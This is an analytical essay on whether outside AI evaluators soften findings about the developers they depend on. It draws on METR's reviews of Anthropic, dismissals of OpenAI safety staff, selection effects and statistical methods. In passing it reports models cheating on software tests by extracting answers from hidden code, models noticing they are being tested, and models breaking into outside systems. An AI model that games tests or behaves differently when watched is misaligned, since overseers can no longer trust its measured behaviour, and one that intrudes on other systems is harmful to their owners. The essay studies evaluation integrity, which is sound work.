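The best-documented case of an evaluator criticising a developer it relied on is METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it also considered other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

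Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

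METR published two versions of its review on 8 May and recommended that readers use the first. The second, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, omits two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the faults. One, which METR had rated significant, was that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The other, a minor one, was that Anthropic's report had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. As a result, METR's verdict on how Anthropic presented the evidence changed from a significant issue to no issue. The second version keeps the criticisms of the survey's design and the verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

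The appendix lists both deleted criticisms and gives the reason for each, and the original is still available, so a reader can check that METR withdrew only criticisms that Anthropic was about to address. Without the appendix, the second version would look like a softened copy of the first. METR took Anthropic's corrections on trust when it published, but promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions on 27 April. The appendix explains the differences between the two final versions, but not what changed in the month before.

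METR defines a critical issue as one severe enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion, and it found none. It also said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory. Under this definition, a badly argued report can avoid the harshest rating if its conclusion is right for other reasons. That may be sensible for readers who mainly want to know about the danger. An investigator could check whether METR used the same rule when reviewing companies on which it depended less.

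In other reviews too, METR accepts the conclusion and criticises the argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, found the evidence generally clear but named places where more analysis would have helped. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding about the threshold was more awkward for Anthropic than the estimate of a twofold speed-up published on the same day. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions about the speed-up matched his own, and investors in a company about to go public might even have welcomed the estimate. This difference matters because only findings that are unwelcome to the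 developer test an evaluator's candour, and a finding can be alarming about safety without being unwelcome.

How far the May review should change a sceptic's mind depends on how she expects METR to soften its criticism. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that METR softens its reviews of Anthropic to a degree that matters. She guesses that, faced with evidence this weak, METR would publish criticism this sharp nine times in ten if it were frank and four times in ten if it were softening. Her probability that METR softens should then fall from 50% to 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. But she may suspect that METR, if it were softening, would criticise Anthropic's reasoning freely and go easy only on the overall conclusion. She might then expect a review like this eight times in ten if METR were softening, and her probability would fall only to 8/(8 + 9), or about 47%. Her disagreement with METR's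 defenders is then about where softening would show up, and more reviews of the same kind would not resolve it.

Readers also see only the reviews that were published. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, and readers can't tell how many reviews, if any, a veto has stopped. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. The Frontier Risk Report lacked this protection because companies could withdraw without the public learning of it.

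Anthropic had the same veto in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had changed none of their own conclusions. METR's disclosures about four reports from 2026 allow a rough comparison.

| Report | What developers removed | What METR changed in response to developers |
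|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's February report, section on automated research (May) | Nothing | Dropped two criticisms from a second version and kept the first online |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report (May) | Supporting details, which METR noted only if it considered them highly relevant | Minor edits for accuracy, and some added information |
| METR, Hugging Face incident (August) | Most raw reasoning extracts and some numerical detail | Corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
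| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic's August report, section on misalignment (October) | Nothing | Minor wording, clarification and some methodology |

The Hugging Face report stands out in both columns of the table. It is also the only one of the four about a serious incident, which probably involved more confidential material and a greater need for corrections, so this doesn't show that METR was more timid there. But an investigator who could obtain the drafts of only one report should choose the Hugging Face report.

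### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testimony can explain why someone made a change when the documents don't. The most prominent testimony of 2026 came from Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of OpenAI's safety staff whom the company dismissed around the start of October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a joint letter on 8 October, in which they denied foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They said that abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside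 evaluators less access.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, whose account did not involve evaluators, said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked.

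OpenAI says that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once. It gave no specifics, and Forlini reports that it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. However, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it did concern that work. According to an internal memo, OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

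The two accounts may be compatible, since an employee whose job is to brief METR could share more than company policy allowed and sincerely believe that doing so was part of the job. Without seeing the policy and the messages, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a breach of confidentiality or used one as a pretext.

Neither account, if true, would show that an evaluator softened a report. Nobody in the dispute said that METR or Redwood had dropped a finding, and the dismissals cannot have influenced the Hugging Face report, which came out five weeks earlier. METR, the only evaluator that appears in the story, declined to comment. This could reflect fear of OpenAI, but staying out of another organisation's employment dispute is also ordinary prudence, especially for someone bound by a confidentiality agreement.

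The dismissals may still affect later reports, because employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to evaluators will say less. The evaluator will then have less evidence, and its report may be milder than it should be even if the evaluator is frank about what it knows. In the notation for softening, e shrinks while R(0, e) − R(1, e) stays at zero. This is a reason to ask whether evaluators can interview staff in private, as METR proposed in October, according to Reuters. To find self-censorship, an investigator instead needs a witness from the evaluator who can name the finding, say who wanted it removed and why, and preferably produce a dated draft.

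### Asking evaluators directly

If no such witness comes forward, an investigator can survey evaluators anonymously. METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey show what can go wrong. The survey's title and opening line told respondents that it would help to rule a danger in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR thought each of these could bias the results or make them less informative, although it saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone. A survey called "Self-Censorship in AI Evaluation" that followed up only on denials would have the same faults in the opposite direction.

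Even in a neutral survey, some people don't want to admit to softening a report. A list experiment is a standard way to protect them. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives the first a list of harmless statements, such as "I have worked on a weekend to finish a report". The second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have toned down a finding to protect my organisation's access". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, the researcher estimates that the sensitive statement is true of 20% of respondents.

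This protection costs a great deal of precision, because the harmless statements add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation s of about 1 and 100 respondents split evenly into groups of n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(s²/n₁ + s²/n₂) = √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2.

If the true prevalence is 20%, the standard error is as large as the prevalence. An estimate of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval from about −19% to 59%, which is consistent with no evaluators softening or with most of them softening. The experiment would detect the effect about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 780 respondents, which is probably more than the number of people who do this work with access granted by developers. A better choice of harmless statements could reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, but the interval would still run from about 0% to 40%.

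With so few people, a direct anonymous question may be better than a list experiment. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluators have softened a finding and half of them deny it. The direct survey would show about 10%, which is 10 percentage points too low, while the list experiment would typically be off by about 20 points. Even if all 20 denied it, the direct survey would be off by 20 points, no worse than the list experiment's typical error. If nobody falsely confesses, the direct result is also a lower bound for the people surveyed.

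No form of questioning helps when evaluators don't know that they have softened anything. They may sincerely believe they left out an unflattering claim because it was weak, even if they would have kept an equally weak claim that favoured the developer. They would honestly answer "no" if asked directly whether they had self-censored, and they would leave the sensitive statement out of their count in a list experiment.

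## Building the sample: who is given access, and how few reports there are

Evaluators may not know that they have softened a finding, and outsiders rarely see the drafts that would show it. An investigator can instead compare published reports and look for a pattern, such as fewer unfavourable findings from the evaluators who depend most on developers. But there are very few reports, and they are not a random sample, because developers choose which evaluators get access, evaluators choose whose terms to accept, and some assessments are never published. This selection can produce the same pattern without any self-censorship, or hide self-censorship that did occur.

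### How developers and evaluators choose each other

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that developers have a good deal of influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and recommends standard contract terms to stop companies "shopping for favorable auditors." A developer that shops in this way doesn't need to pressure anyone, because it can invite evaluators it expects to be gentle and let them report exactly what they think.

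Anthropic's criteria for choosing evaluators would not prevent it from favoring lenient ones. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the company wants evaluators who are competent and independent, which excludes those who hold its shares or receive its funding. Several candidates may meet these criteria, and if Anthropic chose the one with the most lenient record, outsiders would not know why it had passed over the others.

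OpenAI chose both the evaluators and the topics for its November 2026 programme. It asked METR to start with the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz, who criticised the programme's terms, called the four assessors good picks. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the four, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

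Developers can also shut critics out. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief, reviewed the policies of seven large developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. It reports that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. Suspended researchers publish less, so later samples contain fewer of the people most willing to publish bad news. The brief is mostly about people who test released models through ordinary accounts, so it is weaker evidence about evaluators whom developers invite.

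METR's history with Anthropic is evidence against the idea that the company simply excludes blunt evaluators. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, but the company still invited it to study internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks from mid-August, with access that METR called "unprecedented", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In October, Anthropic made METR the only evaluator in its top tier. But METR is so well known that journalists would have noticed its exclusion, and it had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A small firm that wrote the same review might not be invited back, and hardly anyone would hear about it.

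Evaluators do some of the selecting themselves. The signatories of the September open letter asked for full editorial control, and an evaluator that insists on it will turn down a contract that doesn't grant it. Those who accept are, on average, the ones who mind such restrictions least. If they also tend to write milder reports, an investigator will find milder reports under stricter contracts even if no contract changed what anyone wrote.

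### Accenture's Faculty and the objection to commercial ties

The best-known dispute over a developer's choice of evaluator concerns Faculty. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. The open letter argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess, a test Accenture would fail. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, so Accenture may also fail Anthropic's own funding criterion, unless that criterion covers investments and grants but not fees.

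Anthropic says nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about direct payment, since someone has to pay and the nonprofits offer a comparison. But it doesn't address the objection about the joint business well, because that business would give Accenture something to lose even if a foundation paid for all of Faculty's evaluation.

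If Faculty's first reports turn out milder than METR's, Faculty might have softened them to protect the joint business, which would be self-censorship. Or it might always have written that way, in which case Anthropic selected a mild evaluator. Comparing Faculty with METR can't separate these explanations, because the two organizations also differ in payment, methods and access. Reports that Faculty wrote on other companies' systems before the partnership would be more useful, since they would show how blunt it was when Anthropic's business was not at stake.

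### How selection changes an average

Suppose there are ten blunt evaluators, whose reports are unfavourable 40% of the time, and ten mild ones, whose reports are unfavourable 20% of the time. Each writes the same number of reports, and all of them say what they think. They differ only in what they test and how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. The overall rate of unfavourable reports is

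(10 × 40% + 10 × 20%) / 20 = 30%.

Then five of the blunt evaluators lose their access. The rate becomes

(5 × 40% + 10 × 20%) / 15 = 26.7%.

A critic comparing the two periods would find unfavourable reports about a ninth less common, although no evaluators had softened their findings. The public still loses something, because it hears less from the evaluators who are quickest to raise an alarm. But the developer caused that loss, and stronger publication rights for the remaining evaluators would not reverse it.

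Selection can also hide softening. Suppose instead that fear of losing access leads all twenty evaluators to tone down one unfavourable report in four. The blunt group's rate falls from 40% to 30% and the mild group's from 20% to 15%. Meanwhile, the developer drops the ten mild evaluators because of complaints that its evaluators are too friendly. The remaining ten write unfavourable reports 30% of the time, the same as the overall rate before the softening.

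| | Blunt evaluators | Mild evaluators | Overall rate | Softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 at 40% | 10 at 20% | 30% | None |
| Five blunt evaluators lose access | 5 at 40% | 10 at 20% | 26.7% | None |
| All soften, and the mild ones lose access | 10 at 30% | None | 30% | One unfavourable report in four |

Following the same evaluators over time gives the right answer in both cases. The five blunt evaluators who kept their access still write unfavourable reports 40% of the time, while the rate among the ten who softened has fallen from 40% to 30%. But the investigator needs enough reports from each evaluator to estimate its individual rate, and an evaluator that publishes two a year takes a decade to produce twenty. The method also provides no information about evaluators who lost access. If losing five colleagues frightened the others into softening their reports, the exclusion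 and the softening would happen together, and the investigator would have to measure each separately.

### Assessments that end without a report

Some assessments may never be reported publicly, though the examples so far assume that all of them are. In METR's pilot in February and March 2026, each participating company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information in the public report. METR wrote each company's private report before that approval, so a company could have read METR's findings and withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part.

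Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether other companies joined and left. Suppose that six companies had joined, and that METR's private reports scored four of them at 3 out of 10 for severity and the other two at 8. If those two left, the published average would be 3 instead of (4 × 3 + 2 × 8) / 6 = 4.7, even if METR softened nothing. The option to leave could also cause softening, because an evaluator that wants a company to stay has a reason to be gentle in the private report.

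METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. Its second exercise, from August to October, covered only Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It is unclear whether this exercise kept the silent exit. The redaction statement at the top of METR's report doesn't mention withdrawal.

The answer would affect how to interpret the fall from four companies to one. The other three may have declined, started and left, or never been invited. It is quite plausible that they were never invited, since Anthropic invited METR and the two may have planned the work as private from the start. An investigator should ask METR whether any other company began the exercise and whether Anthropic could have ended it without an announcement. If so, readers might never have learned that METR spent 11 weeks there.

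Outsiders cannot work out how many reports are missing because they don't know how many assessments began. METR (2026) explains in *How We Protect Confidential Information* that only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is working with on an unreleased model, and that they refer to the model by a codename. This secrecy is sensible, but it means that an investigator can count METR's published reports without knowing what share of its assessments led to one.

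METR names Amazon among five companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access and tokens. METR's lists of its reports include none on either company. These cases are reasons to ask METR what the work was and whether it ended in a written assessment, but they are not evidence of a suppressed finding. A pilot can consist of advice on how to run a test, and the access xAI gave may have served METR's general research.

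An assessment is much easier to follow if the public knows about it. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of outside organisations. METR's lists up to 5 November contain no report on them, which is unremarkable for an investigation only weeks old. If there is still nothing after a year, journalists will know which report to ask for. Evaluators could let outsiders follow all their work in this way by announcing each assessment when it starts or, if the developer's plans are secret, by publishing at the end of each year how many they began and how many they finished.

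Even then, some assessments would be left unfinished for reasons other than self-censorship. A model may remark so often that it is being tested that its good behaviour in the tests proves little. An evaluator that declines to give a verdict for this reason is being careful, though the lack of a verdict is also convenient for the developer. The evaluator can remove most of the doubt about its motives by publishing a short note on what it tried and why it stopped.

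### Counting the published reports

METR's reports are the easiest to count, because it labels many of them "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The count here includes a report if the evaluator published it and the developer cooperated by providing access. Two versions of the same review count as one report, and the count runs to 5 November 2026.

METR's list of model evaluations has 15 entries, 12 of them partnerships. Its *Featured Research* adds seven partnership reports that are not model evaluations, from October 2025 to August 2026. Its *Updates* adds three from October and November 2026 that also relied on access, and the study of research acceleration at Anthropic brings the total to 23. The lists need to be combined because the Updates page omits both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report.

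| METR reports made with developer access | OpenAI only | Anthropic only | Several companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of models | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Reviews of a developer's own risk report or methods | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Tests of a developer's monitoring system | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Incident investigations and wider risk assessments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |

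Google and Meta appear only once, in the pilot. Eleven of the 23 reports date from 2026, eight from 2025, three from 2024 and one from 2023. The terms changed over that period, so even fewer reports were written under any one set of terms.

The three reports that METR wrote without company involvement are all about DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models. These reports are hard to use as a comparison group, even though METR had less to lose in writing them, because they differ from its other reports in two more ways. The other reports cover American models, and METR had help testing those models. Either difference could explain a gap in severity between the two sets of reports.

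A count for all evaluators would be larger, because it would include Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. It would leave out the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI published that account itself, and readers can't tell from a developer's summary what the evaluator chose to omit. Redwood's joint work with METR on the Hugging Face incident and on OpenAI's monitoring is already in the table, so counting it again under Redwood's name would inflate the sample.

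Others should be able to check whatever rule an investigator adopts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* is a good example. For its study of AI evaluation in Africa, it searched more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 for eligibility and kept the 12 that met published criteria. Two of the 12 were doubtful because they reviewed other evaluations instead of testing models, so the paper checked that its main categories still held without them.

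### Deciding which reports are unfavourable

An investigator then has to label each report as favourable or unfavourable, and the definition of "unfavourable" can decide the result. In its May and November reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but disputed something else important in the company's account. The share of unfavourable reviews is 0% if the label means that the evaluator disputes the developer's conclusion about catastrophic risk, and 100% if it means that the evaluator disputes anything important in the developer's account.

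Other reports do not address the question. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covers whether the model could accelerate AI research, and it states that it does not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals and limits. A coder who recorded it as favourable on alignment would be inventing a finding. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

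Reports also differ in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the acceleration study drew on weeks of data and interviews. Giving each report a simple label would weight the two equally. An investigator should fix the coding rule before reading the reports, have two people apply it separately, and also publish the result under at least one reasonable alternative rule. Ideally the coders wouldn't know who wrote each report, although anyone who follows the field will quickly recognise METR's.

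### Why 23 reports by one evaluator count for fewer

Even if every label were correct, METR's 23 reports would not be 23 independent observations of how evaluators behave. The same people write many of them, with the same standard of evidence and the same relationships to protect. In March METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. If a habit of gentle phrasing affected the first review, it almost certainly affected the second, so an investigator learns little more from reading both than from reading one. The two reports of 5 November also came from a single exercise.

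Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation between reports that comes from who wrote them. If one evaluator writes m reports, they carry about as much information about evaluators in general as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent reports. With m = 23 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, this is 23 / 5.4, or about 4.3. Further METR reports would barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5. Finding one more evaluator is worth more than finding ten more reports by METR.

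Clustering matters less if the question is only about METR. An investigator could compare the reports METR wrote under approval rights with those it wrote later under looser terms, and its style would be much the same in both sets. But the result would not apply to Apollo or Faculty, and the models became more capable while the terms were changing.

### What a handful of evaluators can show

Suppose a new law guarantees three of six evaluators access, and those three then publish harsher reports than the others. A permutation test measures how surprising this would be if the guarantee had no effect. If it had none, each evaluator would have published the same reports with or without it, so the investigator can reassign the guarantee to any three evaluators and leave the reports unchanged. The investigator calculates the difference in average severity for each of the 20 ways to choose three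 evaluators, and the p-value is the proportion that give a difference at least as large as the actual one.

The real grouping is always one of the 20, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Even if the evaluators with guaranteed access all scored 10 and the others all scored 0, the p-value would still be 0.05. A two-sided test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, can't go below 2/20. With four evaluators, two of them with guaranteed access, there are only six groupings, so the one-sided minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17. More reports from each evaluator would make the averages more precise but would not add groupings. Eight evaluators, four of them with guaranteed access, would lower the one-sided minimum to 1/70.

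Current arrangements are near the bottom of this range. Von Arx said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, so comparing those two with the others can't give a p-value below 1/6. METR is the only member of Anthropic's top tier. Punto Informatico also names Accenture (with Faculty), SecureBio and Hugging Face as evaluators that Anthropic has contacted, and comparing METR with those three can't give a p-value below 1/4. Both figures assume that every grouping was equally likely, but the developers chose who got access instead of assigning it at random, so the p-values don't have their usual meaning.

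Comparing individual reports instead of evaluators avoids the floor, but it requires far more reports than exist. Suppose that dependence reduces the rate of unfavourable reports from 30% to 20%, and that an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The standard formula, in which 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to those two choices, gives the number of reports needed in each group:

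n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

At its 2026 pace of about 13 reports a year, METR would take 22 years to fill one group. The formula also treats the reports as independent. If each evaluator contributed ten reports and ρ were 0.2, each group would need 2.8 times as many, or about 810 reports from 81 evaluators. Detecting the smaller fall from 30% to 26.7%, which came from excluding five blunt evaluators, would take about 2,900 reports per group even without clustering.

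With 23 reports, an investigator could miss the complete disappearance of unfavourable findings. Say that METR wrote 12 of them when it depended little on the developer and 11 when it depended a great deal, and that four of the 12 were unfavourable and none of the 11. If dependence made no difference, the chance that all four would fall in the group of 12 is

C(12, 4) / C(23, 4) = 495 / 8,855 ≈ 5.6%,

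where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reports from n. That just misses the conventional 5% threshold, before any allowance for clustering.

Scoring severity from 0 to 10 would help, because a label of favourable or unfavourable discards most of what a report contains. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and dependence lowered them by 1 point on average, the investigator would need about 63 independent reports in each group instead of 290. The field has not produced that many under comparable terms, but scoring severity is the easiest improvement available because it requires only more careful reading.

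### How little one bland report says

Critics often start from a single report that seems too mild. Bayes' rule shows how far this should move them. Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that an evaluator censors itself and that it doesn't. She expects a bland report 80% of the time if it does. But most tests of most models find nothing dramatic, so she also expects one 70% of the time if it doesn't. After reading a bland report, her probability that the evaluator censors itself should be

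(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.4 / 0.75 ≈ 53%.

Her estimate has risen by about 3 percentage points. An alarming report should change it more, lowering it from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%, because alarming reports are rarer and their frequency differs proportionally more between the two kinds of evaluator.

Evidence from reports can accumulate, but slowly. Seventeen independent bland reports in a row would raise her probability that the evaluator is self-censoring from 50% to about 90%, though a frank evaluator would hardly ever write 17 in a row. A typical frank evaluator would write 14 bland reports in 20, which should lower her probability to 36%, and a typical self-censoring one would write 16, which should raise it to 63%. A difference of two reports in 20 is therefore enough to change which way she leans, and whether a report counts as bland depends on the coding rule.

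## Separating softened findings from weaker testing

Two frank evaluators can publish different findings about the same model because one tested it harder. A critic who sees only that one report is milder may call it softened. To check, an investigator has to find out what testing each evaluator did and how much of the difference was the evaluators' own choice.

### What changes a result when the model stays the same

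Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that changing the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, assumed attacker or sampling method changes an evaluation's result even if the model stays the same.

How thoroughly an evaluator can test a model depends largely on the access the developer gives. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model and how long it has. Their levels range from only sending prompts and reading the outputs to examining the model's internal workings and training it further. They argue that an evaluator with limited access may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one that it had no time to retest.

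Evaluators may be assessing different models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its document for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider who knew only the two numbers might have suspected Anthropic of deliberately understating its figure, although 1.7 is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

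Safeguards matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request may look like one that cannot carry it out. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, along with its raw reasoning traces, which help a tester tell refusal from inability. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, also affects results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own software.

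The token budget, which limits how much text a model can process in one attempt, has a large effect on cybersecurity test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that recent models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Success rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling, and there are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so halving the budget would lower this model's success rate by about 5 percentage points. The drop would be the same whether the evaluator chose the smaller budget for lack of money, lack of time or fear of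 the result.

Using the same compute budget every year does not make the tests equally hard either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI researchers' tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger budgets helped considerably in mathematics and cybersecurity but less on some other benchmarks, and newer models usually achieved more with the extra compute. An evaluator that never raises its budget will therefore tend to understate newer models' abilities more than older models'.

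A small token budget can still be a sensible choice. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it limits one set of tests to 2.5 million tokens even though this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

Time is often the tightest constraint. SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to the standard SecureBio used for its disclosure, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. METR could not have completed its usual measurement in four business days either, since one typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

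### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can matter more than any of these conditions. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 came from the same runs and differed only in how METR counted cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same basic harness.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
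|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares the figures with METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either below that model or far above it, depending on the rule.

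The time horizon is so sensitive because of the curve that METR fits to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a post from March. In its model, the odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. Suppose that a model with this slope succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks if cheating counts as failure, and on 85% if it counts as success. The two time horizons are

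h = 16 × (0.45/0.55)^(1/0.6) ≈ 11 hours

h = 16 × (0.85/0.15)^(1/0.6) ≈ 288 hours.

The success rate less than doubles, but the time horizon grows about 25-fold. This example only illustrates the mechanism, because the real calculation uses every task and estimates the slope separately each time. The larger figure is also an extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on five of those. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks.

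An evaluator could choose any of these scoring rules without an improper motive. A model that extracts the answer from hidden source code has not done the task, which is a reason to count the run as a failure. The run could also count as a success, because breaking into the test environment takes skill. Leaving it out avoids the argument but discards evidence about the hardest tasks.

It also isn't obvious whether OpenAI would want a run marked as cheating. That mark shortens the model's measured time horizon, which makes the model look less dangerous, but adds to its record of misbehaviour. A company worried about crossing one of its own risk thresholds might welcome the shorter horizon, while its sales staff might prefer a longer one and fewer reports of cheating.

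METR's 11.3 hours came from its standard method, which it did not invent to suit OpenAI. But METR still had to judge which runs counted as cheating. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide on each one. METR also thought the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator with slightly different instructions might have seen less cheating and confidently published a single number.

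METR called none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An investigator who suspects softening should examine this inference more closely than the choice among the three published numbers, because METR reached a reassuring conclusion despite an unclear measurement and relied partly on the developer's evidence.

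### How much can come from chance

Even identical tests of the same model give different results from one set of attempts to the next. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10.

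Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for counts, shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. There were 9 completions in 20 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally able, the probability that the newer one would get at least 6 of them is

[C(10,6)C(10,3) + C(10,7)C(10,2) + C(10,8)C(10,1) + C(10,9)C(10,0)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 18%.

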